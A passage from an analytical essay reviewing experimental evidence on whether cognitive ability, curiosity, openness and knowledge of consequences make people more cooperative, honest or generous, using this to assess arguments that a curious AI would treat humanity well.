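Results from repeated games are more consistent. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every additional 100 points on their university's average SAT score. Universities with higher scores also differ in other ways, such as their students' wealth, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ability.

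Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, came closer to isolating the effect of cognitive ability. They gave students at the University of Warwick a reasoning test, and two days later had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with others who had scored similarly, without telling them how the groups were formed. Each player earned 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, and when a game ended, players started a new one with a different partner, for 45 minutes in total. High- and low-ability groups cooperated about equally at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-ability groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-ability groups.

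Several of the findings count against the idea that able people are more cooperative by nature. When Proto and colleagues asked the players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. The groups also cooperated equally at the start, whereas players who cared more about others would presumably have cooperated more from the first round.

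When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 0.5, the high- and low-ability groups both cooperated little, except in one high-ability session, where cooperation rose. The formula above doesn't explain the low cooperation, because with these payoffs the threshold is only 2/25, or 0.08. But the formula assumes that the partner will cooperate too, which a player can't know in advance.

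Suppose that every partner either cooperates until betrayed or always defects. Against a defector, a player who cooperates in the first round earns 12 points instead of 25, a loss of 13. When the chance of another round is 0.75, cooperating with a cooperative partner earns 192 points on average and defecting earns 125, a difference of 67. When the chance is 0.5, the averages are 96 and 75, a difference of 21. Trying to cooperate is therefore worth the risk if at least 16% of partners are cooperative in the longer game, but only if at least 38% are in the shorter one. Able players mostly cooperated in the longer game, where cooperating was likely to earn more, but not in the shorter one, where that was doubtful.

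Members of the low-ability groups also defected more often just after both players had cooperated. This earns 2 extra points at once (50 instead of 48) but risks losing 23 points in every later round (25 instead of 48), so it is a mistake even for a purely selfish player. Proto and colleagues compare it to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which people fail to apply a rule they know and can repeat.

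If that is the cause, ability should matter less in games where breaking off cooperation brings no immediate gain. Proto and colleagues tested this with the stag hunt, in which two players earn 48 each if both hunt a stag, while a player who hunts a hare always earns 25. Abandoning a successful stag hunt immediately cuts a player's earnings from 48 to 25. The high- and low-ability groups cooperated equally well in this game.

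Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand found similar evidence about motives in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, which compared people's giving in a dictator game with their play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Generous people cooperated more only when a selfish player could not gain by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore a poor sign of kindness in games like those at Warwick, where selfish players can gain by cooperating.

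Able players' cooperation still helps the people around them. *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment comparing mixed groups with groups separated by ability. Less able players earned more in mixed groups, and more able players earned less. The more able players probably taught their partners to cooperate, since the Warwick data suggest they were, if anything, slightly stricter about punishing defection.

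This benefit shrank when players knew each other's scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that disclosure reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because higher-scoring players had less trust in lower-scoring partners. In a game where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes, higher-scoring players tried to force the one they preferred, at least when the two outcomes were not very unequal.

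Cognitive ability therefore seems to make players of repeated games better at pursuing their own gain, which often benefits others too. But others benefit only as long as the player will need their cooperation later. An agent that could get what it wanted without its partners would not have this reason to treat them well.

### Lying and cheating

Higher cognitive ability is associated with more honesty in some studies and less in others. In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (2017), Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the result to the cadet in charge of their unit. Each point earned the soldier another half-hour of early release from the base on Thursday afternoon. Nobody could tell whether any one soldier had lied, but honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so Ruffle and Tobol could estimate how much a group lied from how far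 its average exceeded that number. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance tests were more honest on average. Ruffle and Tobol found the same among 156 civilians whom they paid in cash.

*More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* (Sarzyńska, Falkiewicz and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite in three experiments in Poland. In two of them, people filled in a questionnaire about their opinions and then tried to win over eight fictional speed-dating partners. One partner might be a devout Catholic and another a fierce atheist, so participants could answer both honestly or tell each what they wanted to hear. In the other experiment, people played a spy game in a park and were then questioned about it. They could earn about 60 euros by concealing what had happened, but only about 3 by telling the truth.

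Sarzyńska and colleagues had complete data on 102 people. If a person with an average reasoning score had a 50% chance of choosing a deceptive strategy, someone one standard deviation above average would have a 65% chance. The link was much stronger among extraverts. By the published estimates, the chance of choosing a deceptive strategy rises from 54% to 76% with the same increase in reasoning score for a fairly extraverted person, but only from 46% to 52% for a fairly introverted one.

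However, the published margins of error look too small. With 102 people each classified only as honest or deceptive, the margins should be almost three times as wide. Even then, the overall link would probably survive, but the difference between extraverts and introverts might not. But Sarzyńska and colleagues report even stronger effects in a larger analysis of 135 people that left out some of the other tests.

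It is also debatable whether this was dishonesty in the ordinary sense. The dates did not exist, the experimenters had presented adapting one's answers as a legitimate way to win, and the spies had permission to conceal. Poker players also mislead their opponents, and few people would call them liars for it.

Most of the evidence on cheating in real life comes from schools and universities. Cuadrado, Salgado and Moscoso (2020), in *Individual differences and counterproductive academic behaviors in high school*, summarise their earlier meta-analysis, which found a correlation of −0.19 between intelligence and misconduct. Their definition of misconduct includes skipping classes and making little effort as well as cheating. They also cite Paulhus and Dubois's narrower meta-analysis of cheating, which found a similar correlation of −0.21.

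The correlation Cuadrado and colleagues found between cognitive ability and cheating depended heavily on the type of test. It was −0.31 for broad tests of general ability and 0.04 for tests of fluid intelligence, meaning reasoning about unfamiliar problems. So students who were good at pure reasoning did not cheat noticeably less. Broad tests also measure the verbal and numerical skills that schools teach and reward, and students who have those skills have less need to cheat.

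### Need, skill and detection

A simple model helps to make sense of these conflicting results. Suppose that a lie brings a gain G if it succeeds, that the chance of being found out is q, and that the penalty is then F. Let c be the discomfort the person feels about lying, whether or not anyone finds out. Lying is then worthwhile if

$$(1-q)\,G > qF + c$$

Only c concerns honesty, but ability can affect the other three terms. It can lower G, because a student who already knows the answer gains nothing by copying it. It can lower q, because clever people tell more convincing lies. It can also raise F, as in Galloway and Pudney's model of crime, where able people have more to lose. Ability may also help people estimate q and F correctly.

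In exams, able students are more honest because they have less need to cheat and more foresight, which are the two explanations Cuadrado and colleagues give. In the spy game, everyone stood to gain the same amount from concealment, about 57 euros, and the only penalty was losing that money. Because lying was permitted, even a scrupulous person had little reason to feel bad about it. The remaining factors were skill and recognising the winning strategy, which both favour able people.

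Studies of the mental effort of lying confirm that skill matters. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* (Muñoz García, Gil-Gómez de Liaño and Pascual-Ezama, 2023) describes an experiment with children aged six and seven who had peeked at a forbidden answer. Those who lied about it had better verbal memory than those who gave themselves away. It also describes an experiment in which adults reported die rolls for money while trying to remember a list of words. People with a short list lied more than people with a long one, presumably because they had more attention to spare.

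The soldiers' result is harder to explain in other ways, because all of them could gain the same amount of free time, lying about a die takes little skill, and nobody could prove that a soldier had lied. Ruffle and Tobol's study is therefore the best evidence here that ability goes with honesty itself. It is not conclusive, because a soldier who reports a six to a superior may still worry about looking dishonest, and more able soldiers may worry about this more. The civilians had no commander to impress, but they also reported to someone, so they may have had the same worry.

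Muñoz García and colleagues also mention work by Speer and others on cognitive control, the capacity to override one's first impulse. It could promote either honesty or dishonesty, because people need it to act against their moral default, whether that is to cheat or to be honest.

### Deciding fast and deciding slowly

Many researchers have randomly assigned people to think more or less before they act, by imposing a deadline or a delay, or by giving them something to remember while they decide. These experiments test whether a few more seconds of thought make people more generous, but they don't test the kind of reasoning that Singer had in mind, which would take much longer.

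The best-known of these experiments suggested that thinking makes people less generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had groups of four people each decide how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubled the pot and shared it equally, so for each dollar a player contributed, all four players, including the contributor, got 50 cents. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

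Rand later proposed an explanation like Kanazawa and Fontaine's. People usually meet again in daily life, so they acquire a habit of cooperating, and they need a moment's thought to notice that cooperating won't benefit them in a single-round game. If so, thinking would reduce cooperation in single-round games but have no consistent effect in games where cooperation can be profitable.

In 2017 a team led by Samantha Bouwmeester published a replication by 21 laboratories. Among everyone assigned to a condition, people under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than people who had to wait, which is practically no difference. But about two-thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline. When the team excluded everyone who broke the time rules, as the original study had done, the quick deciders appeared to contribute about 10 points more.

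The second comparison is misleading because it loses the benefit of random assignment. It keeps only the fast people in one condition and nearly everyone in the other. People who manage to read the instructions and decide within ten seconds may differ from those who don't, for example because they are more used to such games or more certain of what they want to do. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the pattern fits this kind of selection and no real effect of time pressure.

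Meta-analyses have disagreed, partly because they include different kinds of experiment. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies and found about 17% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, but only in games where cooperating could not benefit the player. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven et al., 2020) examined 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants and found a much smaller effect. There was no detectable effect after excluding six experiments in which researchers had told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. People could easily take that instruction as a hint to be nice, so it may do more than reduce thinking.

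Most of this work concerns cooperation, where a player's choice also depends on what he expects others to do. Dictator games remove that complication. *Altruism, Fast and Slow?* (Hanna Fromell, Daniele Nosenzo and Trudy Owens, 2020) combined 22 studies of giving in these games, with more than 12,000 participants in total. Encouraging intuition over deliberation had an average effect very close to zero, so people with more opportunity to think gave about as much as those with less.

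## Curiosity and openness in questionnaires, diaries and laboratory tests

Musk's argument depends on curiosity, or how much people want to find things out. Intelligence tests measure how well people reason, and deadlines change how long they think, but neither has much to do with curiosity. Psychologists have studied curiosity mainly as an aid to learning and have less often asked how curious people treat others.

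### Measuring curiosity

Researchers usually measure curiosity by asking people to describe themselves. In *Curiosity Protects Against Interpersonal Aggression*, Kashdan, DeWall and colleagues (2013) used versions of a questionnaire on which people rate, from 1 to 5, how well statements about seeking information and new experiences describe them. Psychologist Jordan Litman's questionnaire, also common, has separate questions for deprivation curiosity and for interest curiosity, which is the pleasure of exploring. People who score high on one kind tend to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5).

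In *Inquisitive but not discerning*, Zedelius, Gross and Schooler (2022) gave 525 Americans a trivia quiz and found that people with more interest curiosity got slightly more answers right, so these questionnaires do measure something real. But the same people also rated themselves further above the average person on desirable traits such as friendliness, although they were no more likely than others to overrate their quiz scores. As with the surveys of ability and altruism, flattering self-ratings could produce a link between curiosity and kindness in any study that relies on self-description.

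Curiosity overlaps with openness to experience, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, along with conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kashdan and colleagues report correlations of about 0.30 to 0.50 between the two, which means they share 9% to 25% of their variation. Openness also includes a vivid imagination, a love of art and poetry, and unconventional values. Someone who paints and reads poetry may score high on openness but have no wish to learn how a boiler works. Findings about openness are therefore only a rough guide to curiosity, though there are far more of them than findings about curiosity itself.

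### Four studies of aggression

The four studies by Kashdan and colleagues, all of university students, provide the most direct evidence that curious people treat others better. In a survey, 64 students rated how likely they were to become physically aggressive if a partner provoked them in each of 20 ways, such as by ridiculing them. More curious students expected to be less aggressive (a correlation of −0.27), though with so few people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.48. Curious students were also more narcissistic (a correlation of 0.41), and narcissistic students expected to be more aggressive, so curiosity wasn't just part of a generally pleasant character.

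Kashdan and colleagues had 150 students fill in an online diary three times a week for 25 days to test whether curiosity comes before lower aggression or after it. Students recorded how curious they had been that day and how much they agreed with statements such as that they might hit someone if provoked enough. When students had been more curious than usual for them, they reported slightly less aggression in the next entry, even after accounting for their earlier aggression. Aggression did not clearly predict later curiosity.

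Comparing students with themselves rules out differences in upbringing, but a few good nights' sleep could still make a student first more curious and then less irritable. The link from curiosity to aggression just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04, where p is the chance of a result at least this large if there is no real link) and the reverse link missed it (p = 0.19), but this doesn't show that the first link is stronger.

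The effect was also small. Kashdan and colleagues express it as r = 0.17, but this figure mostly reflects how confidently they could distinguish the effect from zero. Their raw estimate implies that if a student's curiosity rose five points on a scale from 4 to 20, their aggression score would be only 3% to 7% lower in the next entry, depending on which logarithm the researchers applied to the scores.

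In another diary study, 110 students logged every face-to-face conversation of ten minutes or more for two weeks, nearly 3,800 in all. In 271 of these, someone hurt their feelings, and the students rated how much they had said nasty or critical things in return. More curious students reported doing this less (r = 0.21). The link held when the offender was a friend, partner, roommate or relative (r = 0.26), but was not clear for strangers, colleagues or casual friends (r = 0.08).

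Kashdan and colleagues conclude that curiosity matters most in close relationships, but these data provide little evidence for this. Fewer than a quarter of the offenders were people the student barely knew, so the estimate for that group is very imprecise. The two raw effects were −0.75 and −0.43 on a nine-point scale, and the difference between them has a margin of error of about ±1.2, roughly four times its size.

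The last study measured behaviour instead of relying on reports. The researchers recruited 132 students in romantic relationships and told each couple they would compete over 33 rounds to press a button faster. The winner of each round could play white noise through the loser's headphones, choosing its volume (up to 105 decibels) and duration (up to two and a half seconds). Overall, more curious students chose milder blasts (r = 0.17). Curiosity was linked to less aggression in couples who had been together for about six months, but not in those who had been together for about three years.

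The published p-values for this study match one-sided tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With the usual two-sided tests, the overall link is borderline (p = 0.05). The difference between new and old couples is statistically significant, but not after the researchers adjusted for the students' self-control (p = 0.09).

All four studies found effects in the same direction, which is reassuring, but each main result only just reached significance. If the true effects were exactly as large as the published ones, each study would have had slightly better than an even chance of reaching significance, and all four would have done so about one time in eleven. Kashdan and colleagues may have been lucky, but psychologists at the time often tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, which makes published effects too large. Kashdan and colleagues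 ask for caution until others replicate the findings, ideally with people who aren't students and with experiments that raise curiosity directly. Until then, the most reasonable reading is that curious people are probably a little less aggressive, though nobody has measured the difference well.

They argue that new partners still have a lot to discover about each other, so a curious person has a reason not to spoil the relationship. Once there is less to learn, curious people may look for novelty elsewhere. This bears on the interest route because Schmidhuber expects something similar of AIs, which he thinks will care about life until they understand it. However, the curious students in long relationships were no more aggressive than the others, so curiosity seems to have lost any protective effect without making them more hostile.

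The theory does not easily explain how people treat strangers, about whom there is most to discover. Kashdan and colleagues reply that people become more curious about something once they know a little about it, because only then do they notice the gaps. That may be true, but the theory explains restraint towards friends by what people already know and restraint towards new lovers by what they don't yet know, so it could have fitted nearly any result.

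### Openness, cooperation and giving

There is much more evidence on openness, but it is less exciting. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, combined 770 studies that related personality to choices in six economic games, including the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. More than half of the results were unpublished when the researchers collected them, so journals' preference for striking findings should have little effect on the averages.

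The table shows the average correlations with prosocial choices, corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires. The last column converts them to the comparison of random pairs used earlier, assuming bell-curve distributions. The table includes two kinds of agreeableness because psychologists have two main models of personality, the Big Five and a six-trait model called HEXACO. HEXACO's sixth trait is Honesty-Humility, a tendency to be sincere, fair and modest and not to take advantage of people.

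| Trait | Correlation | People | Pairs in 100 where the higher scorer is more prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.20 | 16,903 | 56 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | 0.12 | 24,282 | 54 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | 0.10 | 13,674 | 53 |
| Openness | 0.07 | 32,284 | 52 |

The link with openness is almost certainly real. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Kline, Bankert and colleagues, 2019), a smaller meta-analysis with the same main title, also found that open people were more prosocial. But openness accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation in how people play. Conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism had no link with prosocial behavior. Neither did a taste for reflection (−0.03), which fits the finding that extra thinking time doesn't make people more generous.

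Thielmann and colleagues had predicted that openness would matter little. They argue that a trait affects how people play only if the game lets them express it, and that the most important opportunity is the chance to exploit someone. Honesty-Humility had its strongest link (0.26) in the dictator game, where the other player is powerless. It had practically none (0.02) among players who could only accept or reject an offer and so had nobody to exploit. The first situation matters most for worries about a very powerful agent, and the trait that best matches it is a reluctance to take advantage of people. HEXACO treats this trait as separate from openness, so a person can easily be high in one and low in the other.

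The meta-analysis covered 51 traits, but not curiosity itself. If curiosity were related to prosocial choices only through its overlap with openness, the correlation would be between 0.02 and 0.04 (0.07 times 0.30 to 0.50), which is too small to matter for most purposes. It could be larger if curiosity is the part of openness that is related to prosocial choices, and smaller if the relationship comes from other parts, such as liberal values or an interest in poetry.

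Results for volunteering and charity are similar. *Personality traits and traditional philanthropy* (Bleidorn, Stahlmann and colleagues, 2025) combined 29 studies, with about 91,000 people in the analysis of volunteering but only about 3,600 in the analysis of giving. The largest links were between extraversion and volunteering (0.09) and between agreeableness and giving (0.14), according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *The Psychology Behind Why Some People Give More Than Others*. Openness "appeared to have little effect", according to *Personality Traits Shape Our Prosocial Behavior*, a press release from the researchers' own university, the University of Zurich. Because the analysis of giving included few people, larger studies could still find a modest link between openness and giving.

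Few studies appear to compare people's curiosity with how much they actually help others, even among work from 2025 and 2026. *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life* (Dawson, Julku and colleagues, 2024) comes close, as it measured both curiosity and prosocial traits in Finnish adults. A data-driven grouping of its questionnaires and tests put curiosity with positive attitudes to science, and put prosociality in a group of its own. The groups may still be related, but this is not what one would expect if curiosity and concern for others were nearly the same thing. The adults then read six articles of varying quality about a petition on peat and decided how to vote, so the study tested how people judge evidence, not whether they help others.

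### Intellectual humility

Some of the kindness people associate with curiosity may come from intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs could be wrong. Zedelius and colleagues found correlations of 0.33 and 0.57 between curiosity and scores on two humility questionnaires. Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso, who helped devise the second questionnaire, reported in *Intellectual humility and prosocial values* (2017) that intellectually humbler people described themselves as more empathic, altruistic and benevolent, and less interested in power.

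Singer's argument gives reason to hope for this link, since someone who takes other people's reasons seriously may come to take their interests seriously too. But part of the link comes from the questions themselves. Krumrei-Mancuso's questionnaire includes statements about respecting other people's views and not feeling superior to them, as well as about revising one's beliefs. People who agree with those statements will probably also say they care about others. A better test would be whether people who readily change their minds about, say, the age of a fossil also give more to strangers when nobody is watching.

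Data from Wylie and Gantman (2023), *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others*, contain a similar hint. Among 305 Americans, those who enjoyed thinking hard were more likely to say that they try to see things from their friends' perspective (a correlation of 0.32). But that skill also helps people deceive others, so this is better evidence that thoughtful people understand others than that they are kinder.

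### Curiosity and false information

There is also evidence that curiosity can lead people astray, but little of it concerns harm to others. The studies of false beliefs concern people's own errors, which harm others only if people pass them on. In the experiments with electric shocks, participants risked shocks only to themselves, and the research on curiosity about immoral people involved no harm to anyone.

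Zedelius and colleagues found that people with more deprivation curiosity are more likely to accept false information. They asked 543 Americans how familiar they were with a list of historical events, landmarks and terms from religion and politics, including 24 that didn't exist. Among people with equal interest curiosity, those who scored one point higher in deprivation curiosity on a four-point scale claimed to recognise about 1.4 more of the invented terms. When the researchers repeated the test with 525 other people, the difference was half as large. Deprivation-curious people also more often thought they had already read sentences that were new to them. People with more interest curiosity, by contrast, were better at recognising real terms and made fewer memory errors.

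Deprivation-curious people didn't overrate themselves on the tests designed to detect showing off. Zedelius and colleagues think instead that these people are indiscriminate about information and so take in too much of it. In later studies, they also saw more meaning in grand-sounding nonsense and were more inclined to believe false news headlines, including some about COVID-19 vaccines. Zedelius stresses in an interview with Dolan (2022), in *New psychology research reveals a dark side of curiosity*, that they were not completely gullible. They were not convinced by the false headlines, but they thought them somewhat likely to be true and were more willing to share them. This may be partly because, as Dawson and colleagues suggest, people who dislike uncertainty sometimes settle for the nearest acceptable answer, whatever its quality.

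Sharing a false story about a vaccine can hurt people who never wanted to know anything about it. But sharing it is a mistake rather than malice, and the participants only said what they would do. The finding matters more for the information route, because concern for other people does limited good when it is paired with a wrong belief about what they need. A grandmother who can't rest until she finds a cure for her grandson's rash, and settles on a bad one, may do more harm than a less devoted relative.

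The evidence that deprivation-curious people are unpleasant is weaker. Zedelius and colleagues cite a study that linked deprivation curiosity to the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and mild psychopathy, and linked interest curiosity only to desirable traits. In their own data, neither kind clearly predicted narcissism. The strong correlation with narcissism reported above came from Kashdan's general questionnaire, which focuses on seeking out knowledge and new experiences and doesn't measure the discomfort of not knowing. The findings on intellectual humility are also inconsistent. Zedelius and colleagues describe deprivation-curious people as lacking it. In their first study, such people scored lower than others on one of two humility questionnaires, but in their second they scored slightly higher on one questionnaire and about the same on the other.

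### Risking pain for an answer

People will accept pain to satisfy their curiosity even when the answer is worthless. Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan tested this in *The Pandora Effect* (2016) with joke pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. Participants could play with the pens while they thought they were waiting for an experiment to begin. Some had pens with stickers showing which ones would shock them, and others had pens that might or might not. People clicked more pens when they didn't know what would happen. In further experiments with unpleasant sounds and pictures, giving in to curiosity left people feeling worse, and those who first predicted how they would feel were less likely to give in.

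In experiments at the University of Reading, Johnny Lau, Kou Murayama and colleagues (2020) showed people magic tricks and trivia questions and offered them a gamble for each. People who won could get to learn the secret or the answer, while those who lost risked an electric shock. The more curious people were, the more often they gambled. Hungry people behaved in much the same way when the prize was food.

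In both experiments, participants risked only their own comfort. Neither tested whether someone who would take a shock to learn how a magic trick works would also let a stranger take it. Many people refuse to impose on others risks that they happily take themselves, so it would be a mistake to assume that they would. In the meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues, people who were more willing to take risks were, if anything, slightly more prosocial (0.10), mainly in games where cooperating is risky because the outcome depends on the other player.

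Sensation seeking, a trait related to curiosity, does seem to go with harm to others. Kashdan and colleagues note that this appetite for novel and intense experiences can increase aggression. A teenager who breaks windows to feel something and a girl who takes apart a radio are both looking for new experiences, but the girl mainly wants to know how something works. Someone who built an agent to seek novelty, and hoped it would behave like the girl, would have to specify which kind of novelty counts.

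### Curiosity about wrongdoers

The interest route assumes that a curious agent will find humanity interesting, so it matters which humans people find interesting. Wylie and Gantman began with the most-watched films and series on Netflix in the United States between November 2021 and March 2022, including *You*, whose main character stalks and murders people. They had viewers rate how moral the main characters were, and found that people spent more hours watching titles whose main characters were rated less moral, with a correlation of 0.13.

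That result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats more than 3,400 individual ratings as separate cases when there were only 132 titles. A correlation of 0.13 among 132 cases could easily be due to chance, although averaging the ratings for each title might make it somewhat larger. The sample also contains only hits, so we can't tell from it whether shows about good people are more likely to fail.

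The experiments are more convincing. Wylie and Gantman showed 305 people the names of four strangers, whom earlier participants had supposedly judged to be morally good, bad, average or ambiguous. People then chose ten times whose character and motives to read about. They chose good and bad strangers about equally often, ambiguous ones less often and average ones least. On the first choice, before they had read anything, they chose the bad stranger most often. People who chose a bad stranger rated their curiosity 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who chose an average one, while those who chose a good stranger rated it only 0.4 points higher. An experiment with 606 other people, who chose between two strangers at a time, gave similar results.

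People can be curious about bad people without liking them or wanting to be like them. Participants found what they learned about bad strangers less satisfying than what they learned about average ones, and what they learned about good strangers much more satisfying. People also have good reasons to study wrongdoers, since they need to know whom to avoid and whom to trust. Participants with more morbid curiosity, which includes an interest in the minds of violent people, were slightly more inclined than others to take their friends' perspective (0.18), so there is no sign here that this interest comes from coldness. Morbid curiosity was also unrelated to enjoying hard thought (0.02), which suggests that it may be a separate taste rather than just a result of general curiosity.

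Participants' low interest in morally average people is a bigger problem for Musk's argument than their high interest in bad ones. Most people are morally average, and participants chose average strangers least even though they recognised that these strangers were the most informative about patterns in real life. Human curiosity seems to favour unusual cases over typical ones. If an AI's curiosity worked the same way, it might be fascinated by a few very good and very bad people and have little interest in the billions in between.

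## Experiments on learning, or avoiding, the facts about harm to others

Experiments can directly test whether learning that a choice hurts somebody changes how people behave. Researchers either tell participants about the harm or let them click to find out. Questionnaires can't show whether learning changes behavior, because curious people differ from other people in many ways.

### The option not to know

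In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) used a two-option dictator game to study both learning and avoiding the facts about harm to others. The game has two versions, which differ in what the anonymous recipient gets.

| | Chooser gets | Recipient gets (first version) | Recipient gets (second version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

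In the basic treatment, everyone played the first version and saw all the payoffs. Taking the extra dollar cost the recipient $4, and 74% of choosers gave it up. In another treatment, choosers saw only their own payoffs. They knew that the two versions were equally likely and that they could click a button, for free, to find out which they were playing. About 44% didn't click, according to IFLScience. Of the choosers who were playing the first version, only 38% gave up the extra dollar.

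The groups were small, but Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result with a double-blind experiment, reported in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*.

A steady concern for the recipient can't explain the drop. Suppose that a chooser values a dollar for the recipient at w times a dollar of their own. With the payoffs in view, B is the better choice in the first version if

$$5 + 5w > 6 + w, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

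A chooser who doesn't click should take A, because B costs a dollar and the recipient gets $3 on average either way. Not clicking is therefore worth 6 + 3w. A chooser who clicks can take B in the first version and A in the second, so the recipient always gets $5, at an average cost to the chooser of 50 cents. Clicking is better if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 5w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6 + 5w) > 6 + 3w, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

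The threshold is the same, so anyone who cares enough to pick B when the payoffs are visible also cares enough to click to reveal them. Hiding the payoffs should therefore have made no difference, but it halved the share of generous choices. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people choose fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another of their treatments that supports this. Two choosers who knew exactly what was at stake decided for a third person, who got the bad outcome only if both chose selfishly. Each was much more likely to choose selfishly than someone deciding alone, so a chance to share the blame can weaken generosity even when people know the facts.

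### Who looks, and whom the facts change

Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 56 results from experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants. When people could avoid the facts about how their choice affected others, 40% did so on average. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone saw the facts (39% versus 55%). However, *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* reports an online experiment in which hiding the facts did not reduce generosity.

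Vu and colleagues also compared people who chose to look with people who saw the facts without asking. Both groups had the same information, but those who had chosen to look were 7 points more generous, presumably because they were more generous to begin with. One can use these averages to estimate how people who avoid the facts would have behaved if they had seen them.

| | Share of people | Generous if everyone sees the facts | Generous if looking is optional |
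|---|---|---|---|
| People who look | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| People who don't look | 40% | about 45% | about 5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 55% | 39% |

The figures for people who don't look are calculated from the averages for everyone. They are rough because they combine many different experiments as if they were one and depend on the assumption that choosing to look doesn't itself make anyone more generous.

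When looking was optional, 62% of the people who looked were generous, compared with 5% of those who did not. About 17 points of that 57-point gap exist because the people who looked cared more in the first place, and the other 40 or so are an effect of learning the facts. A researcher who saw only these percentages could therefore overestimate the effect of knowledge.

Concern for others can make people curious about them. Someone who asks after a sick neighbour may describe herself as curious about people, but she asks because she already cares about him. Musk's argument needs the opposite order, in which an agent starts out curious and treats people well as a result. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by the researchers who conducted the meta-analysis, reports that about 40% of people seek to learn the consequences of their actions in order to benefit others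 more. Such concern could also partly explain correlations between trait curiosity and good conduct.

### Why people don't look

Vu and colleagues think people avoid the facts mainly as an excuse for being selfish. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, object that this doesn't follow from the selfish choices of people who stay ignorant. As the calculation above shows, a chooser who hasn't clicked has no reason to take B, so even a kind person who wasn't paying attention would take A.

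They tested this online with 878 people, who made several choices over ten days. In some choices people weighed their own money against a donation to charity, and in others they divided money between two charities and had nothing to gain. The last column shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who picked the option that was worse for a charity, or less fair, when some payoffs were hidden.

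| Choice | Didn't look | Shift in choices |
|---|---|---|
| Own money or a donation | 23% | 12 |
| Two charities, fairer split or larger total | 20% | 13 |
| Two charities, one option plainly better | 13% | 6 |

When people chose between a fair split and a larger total for two charities, almost as many didn't look at the facts as when their own money was involved. This suggests that people don't avoid facts only to excuse selfishness.

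Individual choices support the same conclusion. Of the people who didn't look at the facts when their own money was at stake, 33% never looked in the other situations either, which suggests inattention. Another 19% looked only when one option was plainly better, so they may dislike difficult trade-offs. Only 21% fully fitted the explanation that people use ignorance as an excuse. They avoided the facts only when they stood to gain, and then chose selfishly, although they chose generously when they could see the payoffs.

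The true share of excuse-seekers may be higher, because people who dropped out of the study were less prosocial than those who stayed, and participants avoided the facts less often in later rounds, perhaps because they had got used to the task. People low in Honesty-Humility, the trait most closely linked to generosity in economic games, were less likely to look at the facts when their own money was at stake.

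If inattention is common, curiosity could make some people more generous, because curious people would look at the facts more often. By the estimate above, about 45% of people who don't look would choose generously if they saw the facts, and the rest would keep the money. Curiosity would probably help less with people who prefer not to know, because after looking they would have to either give up some money or think less of themselves.

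### Meat on the receipt

These games involve small sums and a fact that people can absorb in seconds. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether a class on the ethics of eating meat affects what students buy for lunch. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no effect, partly because philosophy professors report eating meat about as often as other professors. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who wrote *The Expanding Circle*, expected students to buy less meat.

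The trial took place in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students. One group read a ten-page article in which James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video of such farms. The other group did the same with an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of giving it to effective charities.

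The researchers then obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made on campus. The students didn't know that anyone would examine these records, so they had no reason to change their purchases to make a good impression. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. In these records, at most one student clearly became a vegetarian, so most of the fall came from many people eating slightly less meat.

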